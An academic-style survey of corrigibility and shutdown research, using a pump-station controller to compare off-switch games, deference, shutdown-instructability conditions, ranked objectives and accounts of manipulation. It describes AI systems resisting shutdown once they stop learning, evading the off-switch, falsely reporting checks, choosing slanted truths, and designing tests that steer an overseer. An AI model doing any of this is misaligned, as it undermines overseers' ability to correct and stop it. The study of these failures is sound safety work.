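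This error can happen even if the controller argues honestly. Once the check has found the plan sound, the controller will recommend the plan whether or not the check was correct. So the assumption that the argument is the same in either state holds from the controller's point of view, even though its recommendations depend on the facts.

For anyone other than the controller, it matters that the controller's advice depends on the facts. If the controller recommends running or stopping according to its check, and the engineer follows that advice half the time, the engineer allows 85 per cent of sound plans and 15 per cent of flawed ones. An auditor who sees only the permissions can treat each as evidence that the plan is sound, with a likelihood ratio of about 5.7 to 1, which is more than the engineer's unaided judgement would justify. The objection helps the engineer, but the controller learns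 less from the engineer's answer.

One way to get both benefits is for the engineer to record a provisional decision before reading the controller's case. The controller can then learn from a decision it hasn't influenced, and the engineer can still change that decision after reading the case.

Designers could also have a second system argue for shutdown. Conitzer mentions that debate between AI systems may help people assess them. The second system helps if the engineer can tell which side has the better argument. Suppose the engineer instead follows each side a quarter of the time regardless of merit. The weight of permission as evidence then rises from 1.5 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1, but the weight of a shutdown, which the first system had left unchanged, falls from 4 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1.

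### Overseers who make mistakes

Human error weakens the reason to defer even when nobody is trying to persuade the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a noisily rational human, who is more likely to make the wrong choice when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, its gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance of its belief, or how uncertain it is. E[π′] measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with U. P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is unsure and the human is good at telling good actions from bad ones, and less if it has a strong opinion that the human often overrules. An argument that makes the engineer allow almost everything brings E[π′]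 close to zero.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not fix this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round and learns about the human's preferences from the orders. The paper proves that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying. The less rational the human, the greater the eventual advantage of disobeying, although the robot learns more slowly from an erratic human. The paper suggests that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

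Their robot can't speak, so if it suspects an order is mistaken, it can act on that suspicion only by disobeying. A controller that can speak could instead warn the engineer that the hospital's tank will empty, and the engineer may change the order. In many cases, objections could therefore replace disobedience. But if the engineer repeats the order and the controller still thinks it is a mistake, the calculation again favours disobeying.

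An overseer can also look less reliable than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, treat the human's stated preferences as messages to the robot. They prove that a rational human always keeps the robot under supervision. If the human's rationality is limited, this holds only if the robot represents its uncertainty about the human's preferences instead of relying on a single best guess. In the variants they study, the human gains nothing by lying.

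They also show that a person forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions and so seem irrational. For example, an engineer might have no settled preference between sparing the pipes and filling the tanks. If the controller demands a yes or no every night, it could mistake the engineer's changing answers for poor judgement and give them less weight.

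### A machine with the wrong model

So far the controller has had an accurate model of what the engineer might want. Milli and colleagues find that a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant features. They therefore favour giving robots more complex models. Suppose the controller's model includes water delivered and strain on the pipes but not noise. If the engineer orders the pumps stopped because they are keeping a neighbourhood awake, nothing in the model explains the order. The controller may treat it as a mistake and object, or ignore it.

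The game with the reversed sign, which Carey used to test utility indifference, also shows how much damage a wrong model can do. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which value the risky action has. One system in ten has the error and values the −50 outcome at 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The error and the bad case coincide 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game's expected value is negative however the human plays.

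Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, since the faulty system has no reason to obey it. If the designers program the system to obey the order without weighing it against its objective, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. Carey warns that the faulty system will avoid the point where it can receive the order if it finds a way to. He concludes that the theorems about uncertain machines are no substitute for a working shutdown button, because people install a button in case everything else fails, including the machine's model of what they want.

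If the faulty system objected, it would be sincere. It would report that the risky action was worth 54, and an engineer who knew that the action would be a disaster would learn that something was wrong with the system. The objection would then be valuable evidence for shutdown. However, it would help only if the system obeyed the order that followed and the engineer knew enough to see the mistake. An engineer who didn't know about the danger might find the argument convincing.

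### A machine that has nothing left to learn

Even an uncertain machine may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes their argument and a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI and co-wrote the off-switch game paper.

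The argument uses the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure of the colour, so it has a reason to consult people. When they try to switch it off, they argue that it should let them, because they would then make something in the right colour. The AI asks for their favourite colour, and once they answer, it no longer needs them and resists shutdown.

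A machine that isn't sure what people want can generally stay on and learn more before acting, rather than either acting on its best guess or letting them switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this option because the human's use of the off-switch is the only source of information about the objective. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

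Conversation is one of these other sources, because the controller learns what the engineer wants through the same exchange of reasons that makes objections useful. This can remove the uncertainty that made the controller defer. At the pump station, with an engineer who is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is better than acting only while the controller is less than about 71 per cent sure that the plan is worth 10. A few frank conversations with the engineer could raise its confidence above that level.

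Russell replied that staying on to learn is itself an action that people might object to, for instance if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. An uncertain machine should ask first. He saw no problem if the action is guaranteed to be harmless. He also thought the example works only because the AI begins by ruling out everything people really want. If its final idea of their preferences were only 0.1 per cent off, he expected people to be far better off than they would be by their own efforts.

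Yudkowsky answered that the machine doesn't have to be certain before it defends itself. It will stop investigating when further evidence isn't worth the trouble of getting, and it can foresee that point and defend itself in advance. MIRI worries that any learning rule people now know how to write down would end up far from human values. Yudkowsky said that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that does what people want, rather than one that lets them correct it.

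Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no further evidence would correct. The controller with no concept of noise is a small example of how this might happen, because it could receive many objections to its night-time plans and blame them all on the engineer's poor judgement. Russell's reply is persuasive for machines whose models are broad enough to include what people care about, but designers can't easily check whether a model is broad enough, and the shutdown button is there partly in case it isn't.

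Garber and colleagues' results suggest a partial remedy. They prove that if the human can tell the machine everything, some best joint policy has the machine never defer. If both sides can tell each other everything, always deferring and never deferring are therefore equally good, so designers can require the machine to defer without lowering the expected payoff. This assumes a rational human. With the engineer who is right 80 per cent of the time, and a controller that is 99 per cent sure of its plan, making the controller wait lowers the expected payoff from 9.84 to about 7.9. If the controller's objections raised the engineer's reliability to 95 per cent, the payoff from waiting would be about 9.4. Objections would recover most of the loss, but the controller would be obeying because of the rule, not because it was uncertain.

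Other researchers have also recently looked for a reason to defer that doesn't disappear as the machine learns. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when to use limited human oversight and does not depend on the machine being unsure what people want. Benavoli and colleagues would rank a shutdown instruction above every other task, so that no amount of water delivered could outweigh disobeying it. This could settle what the controller does once the engineer has given the order, but the controller may still have a reason to argue beforehand. If obeying "shut down" and obeying "carry on" satisfy the top priority equally well, the controller does better on its next priority, delivering water, when the engineer says to carry on.

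## The view that the test is the overseer's informed control

A system that aims only for results people want may still mislead them. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an operator wants one of three things and tells the system which. Manipulating the operator gains the system a little extra value and shifts the answer to the next item on the list. The system can manipulate the operator, correct for the shift and deliver the right item, for an expected value slightly above 2/3. If it is wrong about how manipulation affects this operator, the expected value is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. A system that follows the instruction without manipulating the operator gets 2/3 either way.

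Some writers therefore judge an agent's speech by whether it leaves the overseer knowing enough to give the right order, and by whether that order will take effect. The agent may care how the decision turns out, as long as the overseer keeps control of it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. U is the human's own utility, and U(stop) is what that utility would be if the agent shut down.

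1. Obedience: if the human orders a shutdown, the agent and any systems it has created shut down with probability 1.
2. Vigilance, which the two indifference designs had to assume: the human orders a shutdown whenever E[U | what the human knows] < E[U(stop) | what the human knows]. The agent must ensure that this holds with probability 1.
3. Caution: E[U(stop)] is at least zero, so that on average a shutdown does no harm.

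They prove that such an agent benefits the human, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least zero. When continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human orders a stop and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as under an immediate shutdown, and caution guarantees that an immediate shutdown has an expected utility of at least zero.

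At the pump station, obedience means that when the engineer presses the button, the controller stops the pumps and any backup program it has started. Without the caution condition, the controller could let the hospital's tank run low, so that stopping the pumps would mean a loss of 50 for the engineer. A vigilant engineer would then allow even a flawed plan, which would mean a loss of only 6. To be cautious, the controller has to keep the tank full, open the bypass or warn the engineer in time to send a water truck. The warning gives the engineer a reason not to shut down, but it helps the controller meet the caution condition.

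### When silence breaks the rule

The engineer's vigilance depends partly on what the controller says. The next table uses the engineer's payoffs and responses from the earlier examples to compare a flaw that causes the engineer a loss of 6, as before, with one that causes a loss of 14. The figures in brackets are the average value of running the plan, given the message.

| What the controller does | Engineer's response | Flaw costs 6 | Flaw costs 14 |
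|---|---|---|---|
| Never says anything | Presses half the time | Vigilant (2) | Not vigilant (−2) |
| Argues for staying on every night | Presses one time in five | Vigilant (1.9) | Not vigilant (−2.1) |
| Says "the plan passed" every night | Never presses | Vigilant (1.9) | Not vigilant (−2.1) |
| Reports good news, hides bad news | Presses half the time after silence | Not vigilant (−6 after silence) | Not vigilant (−14 after silence) |
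| Reports every result accurately | Presses exactly when the plan is flawed | Vigilant | Vigilant |

When the loss from a flaw is 14, only the controller that reports accurately passes. The controller must give a true warning, and withholding the result is a failure. A controller that hides only bad news fails in both columns because it is silent only when there is a flaw, and the engineer doesn't act on that silence.

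The first column is less reassuring. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. But a controller that falsely reports "passed" on every flawed night meets their definition, as long as the average plan is worth running. The definition averages over whatever the engineer doesn't know, and the false reports hide from the engineer which plans are flawed.

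Designers could close this gap by judging the engineer's decision by what the controller knows instead. Running a plan that has failed its check is then worth −6 or −14, and only accurate reporting passes in either column. This stricter test is closer to what "informed control" suggests, but it makes the controller responsible for making sure a tired engineer understands everything relevant.

An engineer can also be vigilant and still stop the pumps more often than necessary, so the controller doesn't have to object when the engineer is about to stop a sound plan, though it may.

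### Influence that the conditions allow

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable agent can still influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about matters other than shutdown. It must do enough good elsewhere to make continuing worthwhile, or a vigilant human would shut it down. In their example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. The pump controller could likewise flatter the engineer into approving a larger budget.

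An agent may even manipulate the human into being vigilant. If the controller raised a false alarm every night and the engineer always pressed the button, the engineer would be perfectly vigilant and the pumps would never run. Soares and colleagues' third condition rules this out because it forbids giving the agent a reason to get the button pressed. Carey and Everitt's conditions don't, because a needless shutdown leaves the engineer's utility no lower than the zero they guarantee.

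Their case for obedience and vigilance rests on what happens if people change their minds. They call an agent "non-obstructive" if, were the human's values and behaviour to change together, the human would still do at least as well as under shutdown. For changes that leave vigilance intact, they prove that an agent is non-obstructive exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. If there is any chance that vigilance will lapse, they can construct human values under which the lapse does arbitrarily large damage. They therefore require vigilance with probability 1, which no real overseer will achieve.

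### An algorithm that needs the answer first

Carey and Everitt turn the definition into an algorithm. The agent maximises an ordinary objective, but only over policies that meet all three conditions. If any such policy exists, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable policy.

Suppose the pump controller pursues its normal utility, which rates a flawed run at 6. If a flawed run is worth −14 to the engineer, only accurate reporting meets the conditions, so the controller reports accurately. If it is worth −6, four of the five policies in the table qualify, and the controller picks the one worth most to it. That policy is to report "passed" every night, which is worth 7.9 to the controller, compared with 4.95 for accurate reporting. The engineer gets 1.9 instead of 4.95. This still counts as beneficial, because the proof guarantees only that the engineer gets at least zero.

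The larger difficulty is that the algorithm has to know when the engineer should press the button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. They point out that designers who knew the true utility could build an agent to maximise it, and instructions would then be much less useful.

If the vigilance condition used the controller's own utility instead, any message would satisfy it, including a lie. The controller rates every run above shutdown, so by that measure the engineer should never press the button.

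Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that don't need full knowledge of human values. Developers could have AI advisers debate a plan's merits, train the agent to explain its plan's consequences, and look for lies with tools that inspect a model's internal workings. To be cautious, they could favour actions with small or reversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short of full vigilance. Their definition is probably more useful as a standard for judging such methods than as something to program directly.

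### Nayebi's ranked objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five separate objectives in order of priority, to try to avoid needing a model of human values. The setting is a version of the off-switch game in which each side sees only part of the situation and the machine can send messages.

| Rank | Objective | What it rewards or penalises at the pump station |
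|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for proposing the plan and waiting; −1 for running it unasked or for switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the switch | A penalty of up to 1 for changing whether the button works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence it sends is true; −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | A penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a list of other goals could be met |
| 5 | The task | The value of running the plan or of shutting down |

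The agent maximises a weighted sum, with the weights far enough apart that a good result on the task can't make up for a lie. For example, if task values lie between −10 and 10 and the impact penalty is either 0 or 1, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. A lie then loses 44 points and could gain at most 41.

In the stated order, truthfulness ranks below both deference and access to the switch. The weights keep it below deference. A controller that had to choose between lying and running the plan without permission would lie, since acting without permission lowers its score by 86. But the weights put truthfulness above access to the switch. Breaking the button lowers the score by at most 23, and lying can lower it by more, because the button penalty runs from 0 to −1 while the truthfulness score runs from −1 to +1. Designers who wanted the stated order would have to give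 the switch more than twice the weight of truthfulness. The conflict doesn't arise in Nayebi's one-round game, where a controller can wait, leave the button alone and tell the truth.

The proof that the controller waits doesn't depend on the engineer's judgement, unlike the results for the plain off-switch game.

The truthfulness objective does much less to keep the engineer informed, because a controller that sends no messages fully satisfies it. Nayebi proves that when the agent learns its objectives imperfectly, the chance of a failure grows at most in proportion to the errors. Nayebi counts acting or switching off without waiting, lying, and having a high impact as failures, but not leaving out a crucial fact.

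Nayebi notes that a truthful message can leave out crucial information. If several truthful messages have equally low impact, the agent picks the one that best serves its task, given how the human is likely to reply. Suppose the plan has failed its check. The controller could report this, say nothing, or say only that earlier alarms were false, which is true. If that last message works as well as advocacy did in the earlier examples, a controller whose task is its normal utility will send it. A controller whose task is the engineer's payoffs will report the flaw. So truthfulness keeps the controller from lying to the engineer, but not from choosing which truths to tell in a slanted way, unless the designers already have the task right or the fourth objective prevents it.

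In the version published in 2026, Nayebi relies on the fourth objective to block statements that are true but push people towards irreversible outcomes. Here, that objective would penalize a message that leads to a burst pipe only if the designers thought to include keeping the old main intact in their list of other goals.

Nayebi explains one suggested item on that list as a penalty for any change the agent's move causes in the chance of a button press. Read literally, this would penalise an honest report of a flaw, which raises that chance from 50 to 100 per cent, so the controller would prefer silence. This explanation is very close to the strict view that any influence is a breach. The formula is milder because it uses the highest chance of shutdown that any behaviour by people and the surroundings could produce, and a report doesn't change that as long as the engineer can still reach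 the button. Designers would have to decide which version they meant, since the explanation discourages warnings that the formula permits.

Nayebi borrows Carey and Everitt's guarantee of benefit, but assumes that the human is vigilant. Without that assumption, the agent can satisfy the conditions in the game and still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, running the task is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth, gets approval and loses 2 every time.

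### Freedom to correct the agent

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes a single aim in place of a ranked list. A model's overriding objective would be to empower chosen people, its "principals", to guide, correct and control it. Harms adds that the principal must be able to fix the agent's flaws freely. If the agent secretly steers a person's beliefs or wishes, that person isn't free in this sense, even if every order they give takes effect.

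Harms illustrates this with a toy scoring rule for the shutdown problem. The agent gets 50 points if its principal can give commands that reflect their own preferences, and 100 for following those commands. It loses 200 for manipulating, disabling or killing the principal. At the pump station, an honest, obedient controller scores 150 whether the engineer tells it to run or to stop. A controller that manipulates the engineer and then obeys scores at most −50.

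This controller isn't indifferent to shutdown. Harms expects such an agent usually to prefer staying on, because it can protect its principal and carry out commands more easily while running. The engineer is protected because the agent minds manipulation more than being off. The rule also seems to give the controller a reason to warn the engineer, which an indifferent controller lacks. An engineer who doesn't know that a main will burst can't give an order that reflects a wish to keep it intact, so a silent controller would risk the 50 points.

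The rule doesn't define "manipulate", and Harms approaches it through physical obstruction. A person walks around a grid and may plant a flag on any square. No square is always out of the way, so a robot on the grid has to guess where the person is going. Harms treats false beliefs as obstacles too. True statements can also be obstacles if they lead someone to a false conclusion or distract them from what they were trying to work out. It doesn't matter whether the person ends up better off. On this account, the message about earlier false alarms is manipulation, although it would get the maximum score for truthfulness under Nayebi's third objective.

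Harms concedes that the scoring rule is too coarse and depends on concepts that are hard to define in the real world. An obvious repair is to compare what the principal values after the agent acts with what they would have valued had it done nothing. Critics objected that this would discourage the agent from helping people change their minds in ways they would welcome, and would stop it from protecting them against manipulation by others. Harms has since written that his fuller formal measure could reward an agent for escaping control and taking over. The account is therefore better developed as a description of what overseers should want than as an objective to program.

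### What developers tell their models

Two leading developers have published rules that address objections. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets Claude disagree with the people it answers to, including Anthropic, by raising concerns, proposing alternatives or declining to take part. Claude may not resist shutdown or retraining, or express disagreement through deception or sabotage. The document also restricts how Claude changes people's beliefs. Claude may use evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant.

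The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on motive. They forbid a model to pursue self-preservation or avoid shutdown as goals in themselves. They also forbid it to steer users towards the model's own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts or by selective emphasis. A model may push back on a request but should respect the user's final decision.

Under either document, the pump controller could tell the engineer that stopping the pumps will empty the hospital's tank. The Model Spec is closer to the formal work on incentives, because under it the same warning would be wrong if the controller sent it in order to stay on. The constitution is closer to Carey and Everitt, because it limits the means of persuasion and protects the overseer's ability to stop the model. Both documents describe what training aims for, so neither establishes what objective a trained model has.

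### Object openly, then comply

These rules suggest a policy in which the controller may openly give its reasons against shutdown before the order, provided it includes the result of its check, and stops once the order is given.

The policy meets the first of Soares and colleagues' conditions if training succeeds, because the controller shuts down when told to. It doesn't meet the second, which is that the agent has no reason to prevent a press. Suppose the engineer stops every flawed plan after a plain report but allows three in ten when the controller adds its best case for running. Under the controller's normal utility, objecting is then worth 0.3 × 5.9 = 1.77 on a flawed night and the plain report is worth 0, so the controller has a reason to object every time.

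Carey and Everitt's conditions can rule out the same objection, even though it is open and entirely true. The engineer knows that the plan failed its check and that running it is worth −6.1. An engineer who gives way to the objection anyway isn't vigilant, so the controller has failed to ensure vigilance. On a night when the plan is sound, the controller could argue just as forcefully and meet all three conditions.

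For the engineer, the policy is still much better than enforced silence. If the engineer allows every sound plan and three in ten flawed ones, the average payoff is about 4.0, compared with 1 under silence and 4.95 under plain reports. When the loss from a flaw is 14, however, the policy is better for the engineer than stopping the pumps every night only if the controller's objections succeed on fewer than about 70 per cent of flawed nights.

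Indifference was supposed to make that percentage unimportant. Under open objection it is the main thing to know, so the policy is a weaker condition that doesn't meet the original one. Indifference and open objection can still be combined. A controller whose objective ignores the engineer's decision, and which earns a small reward for accuracy, could follow the same rule about speaking openly without gaining anything when its objection succeeds. Compared with a controller whose objective depends on that decision, it would volunteer fewer warnings that its designers hadn't thought to reward, but also fewer arguments for plans that the engineer ought to stop.

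## Whether informing can be separated from influencing

A rule that lets the controller object openly but forbids it to manipulate is usable only if someone can tell objection from manipulation. Harms's scoring rule leaves "manipulate" undefined, and a controller can satisfy Nayebi's truthfulness objective while presenting a slanted selection of facts. Philosophers have proposed definitions of manipulation since at least the 1970s without agreeing on one, and their disagreements affect which messages an overseer should accept.

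Suppose the plan has failed its check, and the engineer, who doesn't know this, is deciding whether to press the button. The controller could make any of these speeches:

- A warning: "If you stop the pumps now, the hospital's tank will be empty by four o'clock." This is true, and the engineer didn't know it.
- A one-sided case: "This alarm has gone off four times this month and was false each time. Thirty-eight of the forty joints are sound." Both sentences are true, but the controller leaves out the failed check.
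- A plea: "I don't want to stop. Please leave me on."

Each could make the engineer less likely to press the button. Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, which means offering people reasons one believes are good and letting them weigh those reasons themselves.

### Influence that bypasses reason

Rational persuasion works through a person's deliberation, so defining manipulation as influence that bypasses deliberation is a natural way to separate the two, but taken literally the definition is too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives an example that fits it, subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where a hidden message makes someone buy a drink without any thought. The entry also lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration, and none of them bypasses deliberation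 completely. The controller's three speeches don't either, since the engineer has to think about each of them.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum use a less demanding test, defining manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The warning and the plea pass this test because the engineer can see how each is supposed to work. The one-sided case is manipulation if the engineer has no easy way to find out about the failed check. The same facts would probably pass if the controller first said that it was presenting only the case for staying on.

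Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because people call them manipulation even though they are done openly. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the intention.

Another version defines manipulation as any non-rational influence on a person's deliberation. This is too broad. Graphic pictures of smoking damage may give smokers no new information, yet they don't seem manipulative, and neither does dressing up for a job interview. Treating fitting emotions as part of reason would make fear for the hospital's patients a rational response to the warning, but it would also require a way to tell fitting emotions from unfitting ones, which is close to what the definition was supposed to provide.

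Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use a person's reason instead of bypassing it, by intentionally interfering with the person's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for acting. This describes the one-sided case well, where the speech works because the engineer reasons sensibly from four false alarms. The encyclopedia entry objects that there are many notions of a reason. The engineer may have good reason to leave the pumps on given only what the controller has said, but has good reason to stop them once the failed check is taken into account.

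### Influence that induces faulty states of mind

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make their states of mind fall short of those norms. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Rational persuasion aims to bring a person's states of mind closer to these norms.

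The warning gives the engineer a true belief and an appropriate concern, so it is not manipulation. The one-sided case is manipulation even though it contains no falsehood, because it draws attention to old alarms and away from the failed check. In the earlier example, such a message lowered the tired engineer's estimate of a flaw from 50 to 20 per cent on a night when the plan was flawed. The plea is manipulation only if sympathy for the controller would be misplaced.

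Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standards apply. In Noggle's 1996 version, a speaker manipulates by trying to induce a state that the speaker regards as faulty. Others, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the state really is faulty. In Wei Dai's example, an honest adviser whose judgement is slightly off argues the user into a mistake. The adviser has only helped by its own standards, but it has introduced a false belief by Hanna's. Hanna also thinks, however, that manipulation has to be intentional.

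Anne Barnhill adds to Noggle's definition the condition that the faulty state is typically or probably not in the person's interest. That condition would make it much harder to classify an exaggerated alarm as manipulation if it got the engineer to stop a dangerous plan.

### Pressure short of coercion

A guilt trip may work by inducing excessive guilt, but nagging and peer pressure needn't induce any faulty state of mind, because they work by making it unpleasant to refuse. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to keep on good terms with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King place this kind of pressure between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which is very hard to resist. Most philosophers who write about pressure regard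 it as a kind of manipulation.

The one-sided case exerts no pressure, so it passes this account's test. A single plea is close to a simple request, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg put at the mildest end of his scale of force. But a plea repeated every ten minutes through a night shift would be nagging.

The controller warns the engineer that stopping the pumps will be dangerous, but it hasn't created that danger. Suppose instead that it had let the hospital's tank run low that evening because a low tank would make the engineer reluctant to stop the pumps. The same warning would still be true, and the engineer would still need it, but the controller would have created the danger it was reporting.

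In Joel Rudinow's example, a malingerer fools a police officer into believing that he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist realizes he is pretending, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. He manipulates the officer by changing the officer's beliefs and the psychiatrist by changing her situation. Carey and Everitt's caution condition guards against the second kind of influence.

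### Careless influence

The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he discusses a father who repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She sees exactly what he is doing, but she cancels the trip out of guilt.

Klenk also objects that hiddenness depends on the victim. If a car buyer notices that a salesman is playing on their pride, the influence is no longer hidden, so on this view the salesman has not manipulated them, even though he would have treated a less alert buyer the same way. At the pump station, the controller would stop being manipulative once the engineer learned to recognise slanted reports. Klenk worries that policymakers would then educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

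On Klenk's own account, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have to do so. A rational persuader chooses the method because it reveals such reasons, whereas Klenk's typical manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it hadn't. He accepts that many sales and much of what parents do with small children will count as manipulation, because he doesn't treat the term as a moral criticism.

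Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renames this carelessness "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan with great care. He means indifference to showing people reasons, which is different from shutdown indifference. In an example from Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. Klenk thinks this is still manipulation.

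So even the controller's warning can be manipulative. If the controller sent it only to keep the button from being pressed, and would have made up a hospital if there had been none, it disregarded whether the engineer had any reason to keep the pumps on.

### Where the verdicts split

| Account: manipulation is influence that... | Warning | One-sided case | Plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses deliberation completely | No | No | No |
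| Is hidden | No | Yes, if the engineer can't easily find out about the failed check | No |
| Induces faulty states of mind | No | Yes | Only if sympathy is out of place |
| Exerts pressure short of coercion | No, unless the controller created the danger | No | Only if repeated or backed by displeasure |
| Disregards whether it reveals reasons | Depends on why the controller sent it | Yes, if the controller chose the facts only for their effect | Depends on why the controller sent it |

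Under all of the accounts, nothing in the warning itself is manipulative, and any objection concerns the controller's motive or earlier actions. A designer who accepted any of the first four accounts could therefore allow warnings, as long as the controller had not caused the danger.

They disagree about the one-sided case because some look at the engineer's state of mind and others at the method of influence. The engineer's state of mind seems more important for an overseer, because an engineer who runs a plan that has failed its check is in the same danger whether or not the omission was easy to discover.

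The plea raises the question of whether the controller has interests that matter morally, which none of the accounts can answer. If it has none, sympathy for it is a mistake. If it does, the plea gives the engineer relevant information, as the warning does, though not about whether the main will burst. The same question arises under Anthropic's rule that Claude may make emotional appeals if they are accurate and relevant.

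The controller has to describe the joints somehow, but that doesn't justify choosing the description most likely to prevent a press. A surgeon who tells a patient about an operation faces a similar choice, because either the 90 per cent survival rate or the 10 per cent death rate must come first. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear about survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the limits of this excuse with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, on his way to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Whether the controller's wording is justified depends on how the controller chose it. The engineer can't see that in the sentence, and designers would also struggle to isolate it by splitting one message into two causal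 routes.

### An honest investigation that steers a judge

Requiring the controller to report everything it finds isn't enough to avoid these disputes, as an example from economics shows. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

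With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. A blood-group test works roughly like this, since the culprit always matches and so do some other people.

Let x be the share of innocent defendants whom the investigation implicates. When it implicates someone, the probability of guilt is

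0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

If the investigation implicates every guilty defendant and a share x of the innocent ones, the probability that an implicated defendant is guilty is at least one half as long as 0.7x is no more than 0.3. The largest x that still leads to conviction is therefore 3/7. The investigation then implicates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of defendants, and the judge convicts them all. Out of every 100 defendants, she convicts 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and acquits 40 who are innocent.

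Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when she is exactly undecided. If she didn't, the prosecutor could set x slightly lower and get almost the same result. The judge is right about 70 defendants in 100, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits.

The judge reasons correctly. Her estimate of guilt is 50 per cent after one result and zero after the other, and the average, 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0, is the 30 per cent she started with. Honest evidence can't change a rational person's average belief. But the judge convicts only if her estimate reaches 50 per cent, so the prosecutor gains by raising it to exactly 50 per cent in as many cases as possible. In the cases he loses, the evidence leaves her certain of innocence, which doesn't hurt him because she would have acquitted at any estimate below 50 per cent.

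The same can happen at the pump station. Suppose half of all plans are flawed, and the engineer gains 10 from running a sound plan and loses 14 from running a flawed one. An engineer who calculates perfectly will allow a plan if the chance of a flaw is no more than 5/12, or about 42 per cent, and so would stop every plan without a check. The controller designs the check and must report the result, which takes no effort. If the check passes every sound plan and five in seven flawed ones, the chance that a passed plan is flawed is exactly 5/12, so the engineer allows every plan that passes.

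| Check | Nights the plan runs | Average value to the engineer | Average value to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Catches every flaw | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Designed by the controller | 86% | 0 | 7.14 |

The controller calculates its figures using its normal utility, which assigns 6 to a flawed run. The controller doesn't lie or withhold results, and the engineer knows exactly how weak the check is. The engineer is also vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, because running a passed plan is no worse on average than stopping it. But the engineer does no better than with no check, and misses out on the 5 that a thorough check would have been worth.

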